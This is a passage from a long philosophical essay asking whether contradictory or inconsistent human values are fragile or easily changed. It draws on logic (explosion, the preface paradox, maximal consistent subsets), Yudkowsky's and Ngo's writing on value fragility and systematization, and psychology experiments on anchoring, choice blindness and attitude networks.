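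In *Position*, a 2026 conference paper, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues reject the assumption behind such tests. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and even desirable. They would treat consistency as a norm that good reasons can override, as long as the system makes those reasons clear. Someone could accept this and still worry about unjustified contradictions like the one Ruth may have. To answer that worry, we have to look at how a contradiction affects the rest of a person's values.

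### Four ways for values to be messy

People who call human values contradictory often have several complaints in mind. Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, separates four:

- **Contradictory** values are firm opinions that conflict, such as respect for human rights and a desire to reduce harm, in cases where we can't have both.
- **Underdefined** values are ones on which a person has no strong opinion, so that the answer depends on the phrasing, such as whether we talk about saving people or about people dying.
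- **Changeable** values shift over time, often predictably, because of social pressure, a new role in life or new information, including information from fiction.
- **Manipulable** values are ones that a capable person, or perhaps an advanced machine, can push in a chosen direction by exploiting weaknesses in how people think.

His first category is broader than inconsistency. One of his examples is a person who enjoys food and wants to get thin. These desires don't contradict each other as propositions do, and if cake had no calories she could satisfy both. A commenter on the post suggests calling such values "decomposable", because her overall preference about food balances two parts, her enjoyment of eating and her desire to be thin. If the pleasure of a first slice counts for 3 and the effect on her weight counts for −2, she eats it. If the pleasure of a second slice counts for only 1,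 she stops. Her preferences are coherent, and knowing both parts would help us predict them.

Ruth can't use this defence unless she weakens her rule. If every lie is simply wrong, her rule leaves nothing to balance. She could say instead that every lie has something bad about it, which kindness sometimes outweighs.

By Armstrong's definitions, values that flip when we reword a question are underdefined rather than contradictory. A person can lack a settled opinion in this way without contradicting herself. Armstrong says there is no clear line between the two categories, because underdefined values become contradictory as the opinions on each side get firmer.

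Someone with firm opinions about both rights and harm may waver when a case sets them against each other, and the wording may determine which one she thinks of first. This gives us a reason to expect instability only in those cases. It doesn't suggest that she would waver over torturing someone for fun, which both opinions condemn.

Changing one's values isn't always a fault, either. The same commenter says he valued food over weight until he got fat and had health problems, then decided to value weight more. Armstrong had objected that circumstances aren't all that changes, since people can also change their values in response to what they learn. The commenter accepts this but sees nothing unreasonable in it. He also thinks much of the apparent mess in people's values comes from their inability to foresee consequences. He says that if he could live with each of two choices for a while, his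 preference between them would become much more certain and harder to manipulate.

### Fragile values without a contradiction

The best-known argument that values are brittle doesn't mention contradictions at all. In *Value is Fragile*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals that inherit human values in detail shape it. He asks us to imagine a powerful mind that has nearly all our values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but doesn't care whether the discoveries or the friends are real. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that this last case is possible.)

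Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this damaging, not that every one would. But the values missing from the minds he describes are compatible with the values those minds have. We can consistently want new experiences, real friends and someone to enjoy it all, and those minds needn't contradict themselves either.

A small omission can be costly because of how values combine. Suppose Anna and Ben each have 30 free hours a week, which they divide between friends, music and walking. Anna's week is worth the total number of hours she spends on the three. Ben can't enjoy any of them without the others, so his week is worth the three numbers multiplied together. A planner who doesn't know about walking gives each of them 15 hours of friends and 15 of music:

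| | Ten hours of each | No walking |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 15 + 15 + 0 = 30 |
| Ben | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 | 15 × 15 × 0 = 0 |

The planner's mistake costs Anna nothing and costs Ben everything, although both have coherent preferences. Ben's values are fragile to specify and Anna's aren't.

Another article, *Complexity of value*, says that if we had to finish an AI without letting it learn anything more from people, its preferences would need to contain a lot of information for it to do the right things. A long list of values takes more data to write down than a short one, whether or not the items conflict. For example, a thousand compatible wishes would take more data than the two contradictory rules "always lie" and "never lie."

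Fragility also depends on how hard someone pursues the faulty description. The minds Yudkowsky imagines reshape everything within reach, so anything missing from their goals disappears. An assistant that also overlooked our dislike of repetition, but could only book restaurants, might send us to the same place two weeks in a row. Some of the imagined errors are also large. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips lacks nearly all human values, so the terrible future it would create is little evidence about a well-meaning machine with a slightly odd idea of honesty.

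Values can be fragile to specify even if reflection wouldn't make them diverge. Everyone who thought carefully about life might arrive at Ben's values, whatever they believed at first, and a small mistake in describing those values would still ruin his week. Values can also diverge without being fragile. After years of thought, one of two similar sisters might become a strict Catholic and the other a humanist, while a small mistake in describing either one's values did as little harm as the planner did to Anna. So showing that values are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense doesn't show that reflection would make them diverge, and neither fragility nor divergence requires a contradiction.

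### From one contradiction to everything

A contradiction could still do damage of its own. In classical logic, anything follows from one, and logicians call this explosion. Suppose Ruth applies her rule to her sister's remark about the hideous flat, and also keeps her verdict. Someone could then reason:

1. The remark was wrong.
2. So either the remark was wrong or Ruth ought to burn down the flat.
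3. The remark was not wrong.
4. So Ruth ought to burn down the flat.

The second line follows from the first because an "either–or" statement is true if one of its parts is. The fourth follows from the second and third because, if one of the two alternatives is false, the other must be true. The same steps would prove any other claim in place of the arson, including that Ruth ought not to burn down the flat. If her values included everything her beliefs imply, then according to those values she ought to take every action and also its opposite.

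Ruth wouldn't reason like this, and she would be right not to. She accepts the second line only because of the first. By the time she reaches the third, she has reason to doubt the first, so she no longer has a reason to accept the second. If a valid argument's premises are true, so is its conclusion. But Ruth doesn't have to believe the conclusion, because she can give up a premise instead, as Salmon and Triplett thought the Azande did when an anthropologist told them that whole clans were witches.

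So explosion would destroy Ruth's values only if people believed everything their beliefs imply. Lewis was inclined to say something like this about each fragment of a mind, but he could avoid explosion by keeping the contradictory beliefs in separate fragments. Without fragments, we can avoid it by supposing that people believe only some of what their beliefs imply.

### Why an inconsistent author needn't panic

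In what philosophers call the preface paradox, an author believes each claim in her book but expects the book to contain a mistake. The conflict gets sharper as the book gets longer. If she is 99% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37% for 100 claims and about 0.7% for 500 (0.99^500). With 500 claims, she should be about 99% sure that the book contains a mistake, which is as sure as she is of any claim in it.

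Her 501 beliefs can't all be true, but it would be silly to abandon the book. If a reader convinces her that page 40 has the wrong date, she can drop that claim and keep the other 499. She should still be about 99% sure that at least one of those is wrong, so her beliefs are still inconsistent, and she can go on relying on each of them. Johnston also defends the idea that a rational person could end up with inconsistent beliefs.

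But Ruth can't defend her three beliefs by comparing them to the author's 501. If several propositions can't all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 100%. The author can meet this requirement with an average doubt of only about 0.2% per belief, and so can be very sure of each one, while Ruth needs an average doubt of at least 33%. If she is 99% sure of the rule, of the classification and of the verdict, her degrees of confidence break the laws of probability, a mistake the author hasn't made.

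The preface paradox therefore shows that an inconsistency doesn't have to ruin a set of beliefs, though some may. In Ruth's case, we still need to know how much of what she believes she could keep once we allowed for her mistake.

### What survives every repair

The logicians Rescher and Manor proposed a way to reason from inconsistent premises without explosion. We first find every consistent set of a person's beliefs that would become inconsistent if we added any of her other beliefs. These sets are called maximal consistent subsets. We then accept only what follows from every one of them.

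Suppose Ruth also believes that cheating a buyer is wrong, and that hiding the leak in her car's radiator would cheat the buyer. Her five beliefs have three maximal consistent subsets, each of which leaves out one of the beliefs in conflict:

| Belief left out | What follows about her sister's remark | What follows about hiding the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Every lie is wrong | It was a lie and was not wrong | It would be wrong |
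| The remark was a lie | It was not a lie and was not wrong | It would be wrong |
| The remark was not wrong | It was a lie and was wrong | It would be wrong |

The subsets give different answers about whether the remark was wrong, so the rule doesn't settle the question. They all give the same answer about the leak, and none of them implies that Ruth should burn down the flat. Her contradiction is real, but it doesn't stop her from being honest with buyers.

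This depends on her having a separate reason to be honest with them. Suppose she had no opinion about cheating, and condemned hiding the leak only because it would be a lie and every lie is wrong. Then her verdict on the leak would not follow from the subset that leaves out her rule, so it would no longer follow from all three. A contradiction can undermine any belief that depends on the conflicting ones, so it can affect more of a person's beliefs if she derives everything from a few principles than if she has several reasons for most of what she thinks.

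The results also depend on how we count beliefs. If Ruth has a single belief that lying and stealing are always wrong, we leave out both parts together, and she may lose her objection to stealing. If these are two beliefs, her objection to stealing survives. Two interpreters could therefore agree about everything she accepts but disagree about how far her contradiction spreads, because they count her beliefs differently. So some of the damage can be a product of interpretation even when the contradiction is real.

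Under Rescher and Manor's rule, the author of the long book can't accept any of her 500 claims, because each is missing from one of the maximal consistent subsets. But she must accept that the book contains at most one mistake, because that follows from every subset. Since each claim is 99% likely to be true, she should expect about five mistakes, and the chance of at most one is only about 4%. Following the rule, she would accept something that is very likely false and suspend judgment on claims that are each very likely true. The rule shows that we can reason from contradictory beliefs without having to accept everything, but it is a poor guide to how confident anyone should be.

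### An apple worth two prices

Preferences aren't propositions, so explosion doesn't directly apply to them. But something similar seems to happen when someone values the same thing at two prices. Suppose Cara thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2, and will buy or sell at either price. If she starts with $4, buys two apples at $2 each, and sells them for $1 each, she has $2 left. Another round leaves her with $1. If she had instead bought four apples at $1 each and sold them at $2 each, she would have $8.

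At each step she exchanged things that she values equally. Together, the steps seem to make her value $1, $4 and $8 equally, and more trades could extend this to sums as large or as small as we like. If she thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, then it is worth one apple and also two apples, so the contradiction affects how she values bread too. One bad price could make her indifferent between everything she is willing to trade.

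That conclusion follows only if we assume that her preferences are whatever a long enough chain of swaps would imply. Offered $1 or $8, she will take the $8. This direct choice conflicts with the chain, but we have no reason to say that the chain, rather than the choice, shows what she really thinks. If she has never chosen the smaller sum when the larger was available, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would keep that comparison and drop the muddled ones about apples. So the muddle would affect everything she values only if she decided everything by working out its price in apples.

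A person can also have different buying and selling prices without losing money as Cara did. Suppose a student would pay at most $3.12 for a coffee mug but wouldn't sell hers for less than $7.12, the two median values in the mug experiment. A trader who bought it from her and sold it back would lose at least $4 each time, so he couldn't exploit her. Her two prices just make her trade less often. To lose money as Cara did, she would have to pay more for a thing than she would later accept for it.

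If Cara had become indifferent between everything, we couldn't persuade her to change by pointing out that she was losing money, because she wouldn't mind losing it. She also wouldn't care whether she became more or less confused. Most people in her position would be annoyed to find their $4 had become $1. Their annoyance is good evidence that their confusion about apples hasn't spread to what they think about money.

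### If Ruth thinks it over

A better argument that contradictory beliefs make values brittle doesn't assume that people believe everything their beliefs imply. If Ruth's beliefs contradict each other, she will have to give one up when she thinks them over, but logic doesn't determine which. Her choice may depend on something small, such as which example she considers first. A slightly different start could then lead her to very different values, so the contradiction would make her values divergent on reflection.

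Worsnip's account of incoherence supports the first step. He holds that people are by nature disposed to revise incoherent attitudes once they see them plainly, and that this is part of what makes the attitudes incoherent. If he is right and Ruth's three beliefs are incoherent, we can't expect her to see them plainly and calmly keep them all.

But people do sometimes keep incoherent attitudes that they see clearly. *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* points out that Worsnip admits akrasia, failing to intend what you believe you ought to do, is a hard case for his account. A smoker may be convinced that she ought to stop, notice that she doesn't intend to, and light another cigarette. Many philosophers think that people can do this knowingly. The writer who made the 500 claims is a different sort of exception, since she can see that her beliefs are inconsistent and has good reason to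 keep them. So seeing a contradiction doesn't guarantee a change, though we can still expect one from Ruth, who has only three beliefs to compare and no good reason to keep them all.

The second step is weaker. Even if logic doesn't determine which belief Ruth should drop, she may hold one more firmly than the other. Gupta and colleagues mention a theory of belief revision on which some beliefs are more entrenched than others, so people are less willing to give them up. They contrast a strongly held belief that vaccines are good for society with a weakly held one that technology is good in itself. If Ruth is much surer that her sister did nothing wrong than that every lie is wrong, she will probably give up the rule, whichever example she thinks of first. Reflection could lead her to different conclusions only if she held the conflicting beliefs about equally firmly, or if the order of her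 thoughts changed how firmly she held them.

Ruth might also compromise. When Lewis combined his two maps of Princeton, he kept neither of the directions he had believed in and settled on one in between. Ruth could decide that kind lies are slightly wrong, or that they are wrong only if the other person has asked for an honest opinion. Compromises give her more possible outcomes, but many of them are close to her original views.

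### Counting the ways out

Even if Ruth could resolve each conflict in either direction, we would still need to know how different the results would be. Suppose she has ten such conflicts, each with two possible resolutions, and that settling one doesn't affect the others. She then has 2^10 = 1,024 ways to make her beliefs consistent, which may seem like enough for her to become almost anyone.

But a verdict that depends on only one of the conflicts has only two possible values. In 512 of the 1,024 outcomes, Ruth concludes that her sister's remark was wrong, and in the other 512 she concludes that it wasn't. Suppose she has a thousand moral opinions, ten of which each depend on a different conflict, while the other 990 don't depend on any. If two copies of Ruth each settled every conflict by tossing a coin, they would probably reach different outcomes, but on average they would disagree about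 only five of the thousand opinions, and most of their friends wouldn't be able to tell them apart.

Some decisions could involve all ten conflicts at once. If Ruth had to write a constitution for a new country, each conflict might affect a different clause, so she could produce any of 1,024 documents, and two of them might differ in one clause or in ten. Her contradiction would determine which document she wrote. How much a change in one clause mattered would depend on how her values combine, as with Ben's hobbies, so a contradiction combined with fragility could do real harm here.

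The conflicts may also be connected. Suppose all ten set honesty against kindness, in ten different situations, and Ruth wants to settle them with one general rule. She then has two possible resolutions instead of 1,024, but the copy of her who always puts honesty first disagrees with the copy who always puts kindness first in all ten cases. The general rule leaves fewer possible versions of Ruth, but they differ more on average. The number of possible resolutions is therefore a poor measure of how divergent someone's values are.

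### When the repair spreads

Ruth's reasons for wanting one general rule matter more here than the contradiction does. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo writes that an agent systematises its values when it comes to see them as special cases of simpler, broader values. He compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of Einstein's theory. Just as a new scientific theory has to be simple but also fit the data, a new value has to be simple but also preserve the values and goals the person already has. Ngo calls the wish to preserve them conservatism.

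Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, a single value that covers many of those intuitions. This lets them judge cases that their old values didn't settle. It also commits them to conclusions that most people find hard to accept, so he thinks utilitarianism attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

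Ruth could make either kind of repair. If she is conservative, she adds an exception to her rule, so that every lie is wrong unless it spares someone's feelings and does no harm. She changes her mind about a few polite remarks in ugly kitchens, but she still condemns fraud and still won't hide the leak from the buyer.

If Ruth wants a simple principle, she may decide that lying is wrong only when it does more harm than good. This also excuses her sister. But suppose Ruth is behind on her rent, hiding the leak would get her an extra $300, and the rich buyer would barely miss the money. If nobody would find out, she may conclude from her new principle that she should hide it. She changed her principle to fix a contradiction about flattery, but this has also changed what she thinks about selling cars, where she had no contradiction.

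*Value systematization* describes another way for a change to spread. Suppose an AI has several values and brings all but one of them under a single principle. The one that doesn't fit is now disproportionately complicated, and training that favours simplicity may remove it. Ngo is writing about AIs, but a person could do something similar. If Ruth had explained most of her morality by the good it does, she might begin to regard her respect for the wishes of the dead as a superstition, even though it had never conflicted with anything.

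Ngo thinks the drive for this kind of simplicity is strongest in morality and weak elsewhere. He observes that we rarely feel any urge to systematise our taste in food, so someone who likes blue cheese and hates yoghurt doesn't look for a principle that explains both. People also differ in how far they systematise their moral values. Ngo cites the theory that human morality has five foundations, including concern about harm. Many people in the West, he says, treat the other four mainly as ways to prevent harm, so they condemn harmless but shocking acts, such as eating a dead person who had consented to it, much less often than people who have systematised their values less.

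These are illustrations, not measurements, and Ngo warns against drawing conclusions about values in general from human morality. But they suggest that two people with the same contradiction can expect different results from thinking about it. Someone who is content with exceptions will probably fix it without changing much else, while someone who wants one principle for everything may end up far from where she started. The contradiction might prompt her to look for that principle, but she might also look for one if her beliefs were consistent, simply because she felt she had too many.

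## Do people with inconsistent attitudes change them more easily?

Ruth might repair her contradiction with one small exception, or she might rebuild her morality around a new principle. We can't tell from the contradiction alone whether her views are easier to change than those of someone whose beliefs all fit together. To find out, researchers would have to measure both how well people's attitudes fit together and how far those same people's attitudes shift under outside influence. (Psychologists use "attitude" for how favourably someone regards a thing, such as a bottle of wine or a law.) The best-known experiments on shifting attitudes measured only the shift, but some of them still count against the idea that consistency keeps attitudes stable.

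### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Although the digits had nothing to do with the products' value, students with digits above the median offered between 57% and 107% more, depending on the product. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the lowest fifth.

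The same students agreed on which products were better. More than 95% valued the keyboard above a trackball and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people come to such questions with a range of acceptable prices, not a single price. Suppose a student would pay anything from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one, and her digits are 25. She might accept or refuse either wine at $25. If she happens to accept the average wine, she will then price it at $25 or more, and the rare wine higher still. With different digits, she might have priced both much lower but still priced the rare one higher. So people's choices can look consistent because they remember their recent answers. A shopper who remembered all her earlier choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if she started with no settled preferences.

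People can easily be unsure what a wine is worth, so Ariely and colleagues also had people price an unpleasant noise after hearing it. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave the rest no number. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times each. Participants asked about 10 cents wanted about 40 cents on average, and those asked about 50 cents wanted about 60. All the groups wanted more for longer noises, in similar proportions, and their prices didn't converge over the nine rounds.

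The first number had the most influence. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different noises after questions about 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third noise, everyone had considered all three amounts. Those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, and those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45, even though their last question had been about 90 cents. Bidding against other people didn't remove the first number's influence. When 53 students bid in small-group auctions, the bids within each group drew closer together, but groups that had started from different numbers stayed apart.

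These people were consistent and easily moved, but the instability in their responses seems to have been shallow. In a further experiment, 90 students turned three digits of their social security number into a price before valuing much longer noises. Those with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average, and those with low numbers for $3.55. They then ranked the noise against ten other nuisances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the digits had no detectable effect on where they put it. The digits seem to have changed how many dollars the students thought the noise was worth, not how much they minded it.

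### How well has the result held up?

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with the 10-cent and 50-cent questions. The high number raised prices by about 29%, roughly half the original effect, with a p-value of 0.253. If the numbers had no effect, a difference at least that large would still turn up about a quarter of the time. Maniadis and colleagues called this a failure to replicate.

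Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, reply that the new experiment was too imprecise to show much either way. The original effect was 0.94 standard deviations and the new one 0.26, but the new data were compatible with effects up to 0.64. Nearly half of the new prices were 10 cents or less, and rounding can hide an effect on prices that low. If an anchor doubles someone's price from 3 cents to 6, and they round to the nearest 5, they answer 5 cents either way. Simonsohn and colleagues also report two successful repetitions of the experiment with the social security digits, one of them with real decisions.

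They are right that a weak result isn't evidence of no effect, but it doesn't support the original size either. More recently, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large and stayed large after allowing for journals' preference for positive findings. But that average covers judgments of all kinds, and the effect was smaller, or absent, when the numbers were random and when people had money at stake. Both conditions applied to the students with the wine. Arbitrary numbers probably move prices, but perhaps by much less than the $16 and $56 keyboard prices suggest.

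### Arguing for the opposite

Moral opinions might be harder to move than prices. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested this with a magic trick. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some rated general principles, and others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

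Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had given an 8 to a statement that surveillance should be forbidden would turn back and find the same 8 beside a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now had the opposite meaning.

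Participants corrected only about 47% of the reversed answers, even counting the ones they said afterwards had felt wrong. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three independent raters, who did not know which answers were reversed, read participants' defences of their answers and agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

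The participants weren't just indifferent, since the altered answers they failed to notice had moved by an average of 4.4 points on a nine-point scale. They corrected strong ratings more often than mild ones, but still missed almost a third of the reversals at the ends of the scale. Participants who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals than anyone else.

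These people expressed contradictory views within a few minutes, but the experiment gives us little reason to think they held both at once, which is what Davidson would want to know. They defended the second view because they wrongly believed they had already chosen it. The page had their own mark on it, and the experimenter summed up the false answer as theirs before asking about it. If we showed Ruth a questionnaire with "white lies are fine" written in her own handwriting, she might defend that too, but we would only know for certain that she trusted her handwriting.

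Hall and colleagues considered saying that an attitude isn't real if its owner will defend the opposite moments later. They were reluctant, because that would mean half of the Swedish population has no opinion on the country's most visible moral debates. A less drastic explanation is that someone can already care about both privacy and catching criminals before the experiment begins. She then talks about privacy if her answer on the page is against surveillance, and about crime if it is in favor.

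If that explanation is right, people with the most evenly balanced concerns should be the easiest to reverse, and conflicting attitudes would be linked to easier change. But the experiment didn't measure this balance for each participant. A middling rating might reflect two strong concerns or hardly any concern, so the correlation between strong ratings and corrections doesn't show whether people with balanced concerns are easier to reverse.

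The same trick works on political surveys. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to place them in the opposing political camp, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes. But *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, which used the method in Argentina, found that participants were less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, and that their voting intentions didn't change. So some trace of the original opinion seems to survive even while the person argues against it.

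### A week later

People who defend a false answer for two minutes may then return to their original answer. To check for this, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people for their opinions again before telling them about the trick.

Participants marked how far they agreed with 12 political statements on a tablet. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved across the midpoint, so that agreement became disagreement or the reverse. All participants had to read out where their mark was, and half also had to explain why they held that view. Everyone rated the same issues again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The first experiment had 140 participants and the second 232.

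As in the park, people corrected only about half of the altered answers. Both groups' attitudes shifted, and the shift lasted at least a week, but it was considerably larger among those who had explained themselves. The second experiment gave the same results. People with better analytical skills made more corrections, but people more involved in politics didn't.

These experiments come closest to divergence on reflection. The altered mark was a small accident, and having to give reasons moved people further from where they had been. But they gave reasons for only one answer and had no prompt to consider the other side, so they weren't reflecting the way Ruth would if she laid her three beliefs side by side. A better test would ask a third group to argue for both answers and see whether the altered mark still affected their views a week later.

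A week isn't very long, either. Strandberg and colleagues mention a similar experiment on which faces people find attractive, in which false feedback changed preferences at first but had no effect a week later. Still, they show that a trick can shift someone who didn't have inconsistent opinions beforehand. Nobody tested whether the people who shifted most had started with more inconsistent opinions.

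### Noise, learning or a changed value

People also give different answers when nobody has tricked them. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same moral questions on different occasions, about which patient should receive a kidney. If someone picks one patient on Monday and the other on Thursday, a change in her values is only one of at least three possible explanations.

The first is noise. Suppose a woman steadily prefers giving the kidney to the younger of two patients, but one time in ten she misreads the question or presses the wrong key. The chance that two of her answers differ is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If we asked her on many days, she would occasionally give the other answer, but her usual answer would stay the same.

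She may instead have learned something. If she finds out that the younger patient is much less likely to survive the operation, she may switch permanently while caring about the same things as before. She should then be able to tell us what changed her mind, and the same information should persuade other people who share her values.

Or she may have come to care less about age. The facts are then the same, but her answers should also change in other cases that age used to decide, including ones she has never seen. If she changes her answer only for this pair of patients, a change in how much she values youth is a poor explanation.

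Random error can't easily explain the shifts that Strandberg and colleagues found, because it wouldn't favour the side to which the tablet had moved the mark. Learning is a more plausible explanation, though an odd one. Participants picked up a false belief about their own opinions, and some also thought of arguments they might not have considered before. Those arguments could be good even though a trick prompted them. If participants returned to their old view after learning about the trick, that would suggest they had relied on the false belief. If they kept the new view because the arguments still seemed right, that would look more like an ordinary change of mind.

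Noise can also make inconsistency and change appear linked. Suppose we ask our kidney respondent whether the younger patient should get the kidney and, a few minutes later, whether the older one should. If she slips one time in ten, she will contradict herself 18% of the time within a session and, as we have seen, change her answer 18% of the time between sessions. A more careful person with the same preferences would do both less often. A researcher comparing the two would find that the more inconsistent person was also less stable, although neither had inconsistent values or had changed her mind.

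### Voters who know what goes with what

Some evidence from voters points towards a link between inconsistency and attitude change. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) connect stable political opinions with knowing which positions usually go together. This revives Converse's idea of constraint. If voters who can organise their opinions also keep them longer, perhaps the organisation makes the opinions more stable.

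Someone who knows that people in favour of lower taxes tend to oppose gun control knows something about parties and their supporters, but this isn't quite the same as knowing which views are consistent with each other.

Organised opinions may also be stable for reasons other than their organisation. Suppose a voter has learned her party's position on ten issues and repeats it whenever a pollster calls. Her answers will stay the same for as long as the party's positions do. If the party reversed its position on trade, she might reverse hers the same week, whereas a voter with her own reasons for supporting trade would be slower to follow. The two voters would look the same in ordinary surveys until the party changed its position. An interest in politics may also give people both the knowledge and the stable opinions, with neither causing the other.

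An opinion can also be stable only because nothing has disturbed it. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which people's party affiliation stayed the same for almost four decades, yet in their own experiments a few minutes with a doctored questionnaire shifted opinions on individual policies. Party affiliation may simply be harder to change than an opinion about school funding. But even a single attitude could withstand everyday pressure and still change under stronger pressure.

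### An attitude that holds and then jumps

Research by the psychologist Jonas Dalege and his colleagues, who study attitudes as networks, offers more direct evidence about how the fit between an attitude's parts affects its stability. Suppose Omar supports a bypass around his town. His attitude includes a belief that it will cut traffic, another that it will help the shops, irritation at the lorries outside his house, and a habit of signing petitions for it. Each part can count for or against the bypass, and tends to shift the others in the same direction.

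We can put a simple version of this into one equation, which physicists also use for magnets:

m = tanh(Km + h)

Here m is the attitude as a whole, from −1 (entirely against) to 1 (entirely for). K is how strongly the parts support each other, and h is outside pressure, such as a campaign or a persuasive neighbour, which is negative when it is against the bypass. The function tanh keeps m in range by turning any number into one between −1 and 1. Because m appears on both sides of the equation, we look for a value of m that makes the two sides equal.

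Suppose K is 1.5, there is no outside pressure, and Omar starts at 0.5. Putting 0.5 into the right-hand side gives 0.64. Putting that back in gives 0.74, then 0.80, and the number eventually settles near 0.86 because the parts reinforce each other. If K is 0.5, the same start gives 0.24, then 0.12, and then shrinks towards zero, because the parts are too loosely connected to sustain a favourable attitude on their own.

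Now suppose a campaign against the bypass gradually gets stronger and then stops:

| Outside pressure (h) | Loosely connected attitude (K = 0.5) | Tightly connected attitude (K = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.10 | −0.19 | 0.80 |
| −0.20 | −0.36 | 0.65 |
| −0.25 | −0.44 | −0.93 |
| 0 again | 0 | −0.86 |

The loosely connected attitude changes gradually with the pressure and returns when the pressure stops. The tightly connected one weakens a little but stays favourable until h reaches about −0.21. No favourable value of m then reproduces itself, and the attitude jumps from about 0.58 to about −0.92. Its parts now support each other in being unfavourable, so ending the campaign isn't enough to make Omar favourable again. That would take a push of about 0.21 in the opposite direction.

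In this model, a more coherent attitude is steadier under light pressure but changes more suddenly under heavy pressure, so whether Omar's attitude seems brittle depends on the pressure. When the pressure goes from 0 to −0.10, his attitude moves by only 0.06, while the loose attitude moves by 0.19. When it goes from −0.20 to −0.25, his attitude moves by 1.58 and the loose one by 0.08.

K is related to logical consistency but doesn't measure it. Omar's reasons are compatible whether K is high or low. He might think that the bypass would cut traffic and help the shops, without either thought making the other more convincing. Contradictory beliefs probably lower K, since they can't easily support each other. In the model, Ruth's attitude to white lies would then be mild and easy to nudge, but unlikely to flip.

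The model also treats every part of an attitude as equally important and equally connected, which isn't true of any real attitude. Its numbers have no natural units, so we can't conclude from a survey that someone's K is 1.5. But we can test the pattern of change it predicts. Researchers could increase the pressure on an attitude in small steps, watch for a jump, then remove the pressure and see whether the attitude returns. They would have to follow individuals, because averages can hide jumps. If 70 people stay at 0.86 and 30 fall to −0.92, the average is about 0.33, which looks as if everyone became somewhat less enthusiastic.

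### Which combinations have turned up?

A link between inconsistency and change would be simple if people were always either consistent and steady or inconsistent and easily moved. The evidence includes the mixed cases as well:

| | Hard to move | Easily moved |
|---|---|---|
| **Fit together well** | Voters who know which positions go together, perhaps | People whose arbitrary prices stayed orderly |
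| **Fit together badly** | Readers who kept relying on a withdrawn claim about a warehouse fire | No clear case among these experiments |

Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that the warehouse readers really believed both the claim and its correction. If so, their inconsistency made the old belief harder to remove, because they could accept the correction without giving up the claim.

The choice-blindness experiments don't fill the empty cell. Their participants said one thing and then argued for another, but that reversal is the instability we are trying to explain, so we can't also count it as the inconsistency that caused it. To fill the cell, we would need evidence that some people's opinions conflicted before the experimenter intervened, and that those people then changed their opinions more than others did. The right way to look for this is to measure the connections between someone's beliefs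 before applying pressure, as network researchers can.

None of these studies measures whether people would lose a lot if their values were specified slightly wrong, and we can't infer that from how easily they change their attitudes. A man whose opinion about surveillance changes to match the printed statement might lose very little under either policy, while a man whose opinion never changes might lose a great deal under a policy that is almost the one he wanted.

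Comparing individuals will also take better measures. The shopping-style tests don't rank people's consistency reliably, and scores for how easily a particular person is swayed by an arbitrary number are mostly unreliable too. Such unreliable scores could hide a real link. If the true correlation between inconsistency and ease of change is 0.5, and each score has a reliability of 0.3, a researcher should expect to see a correlation of only 0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.3) = 0.15.
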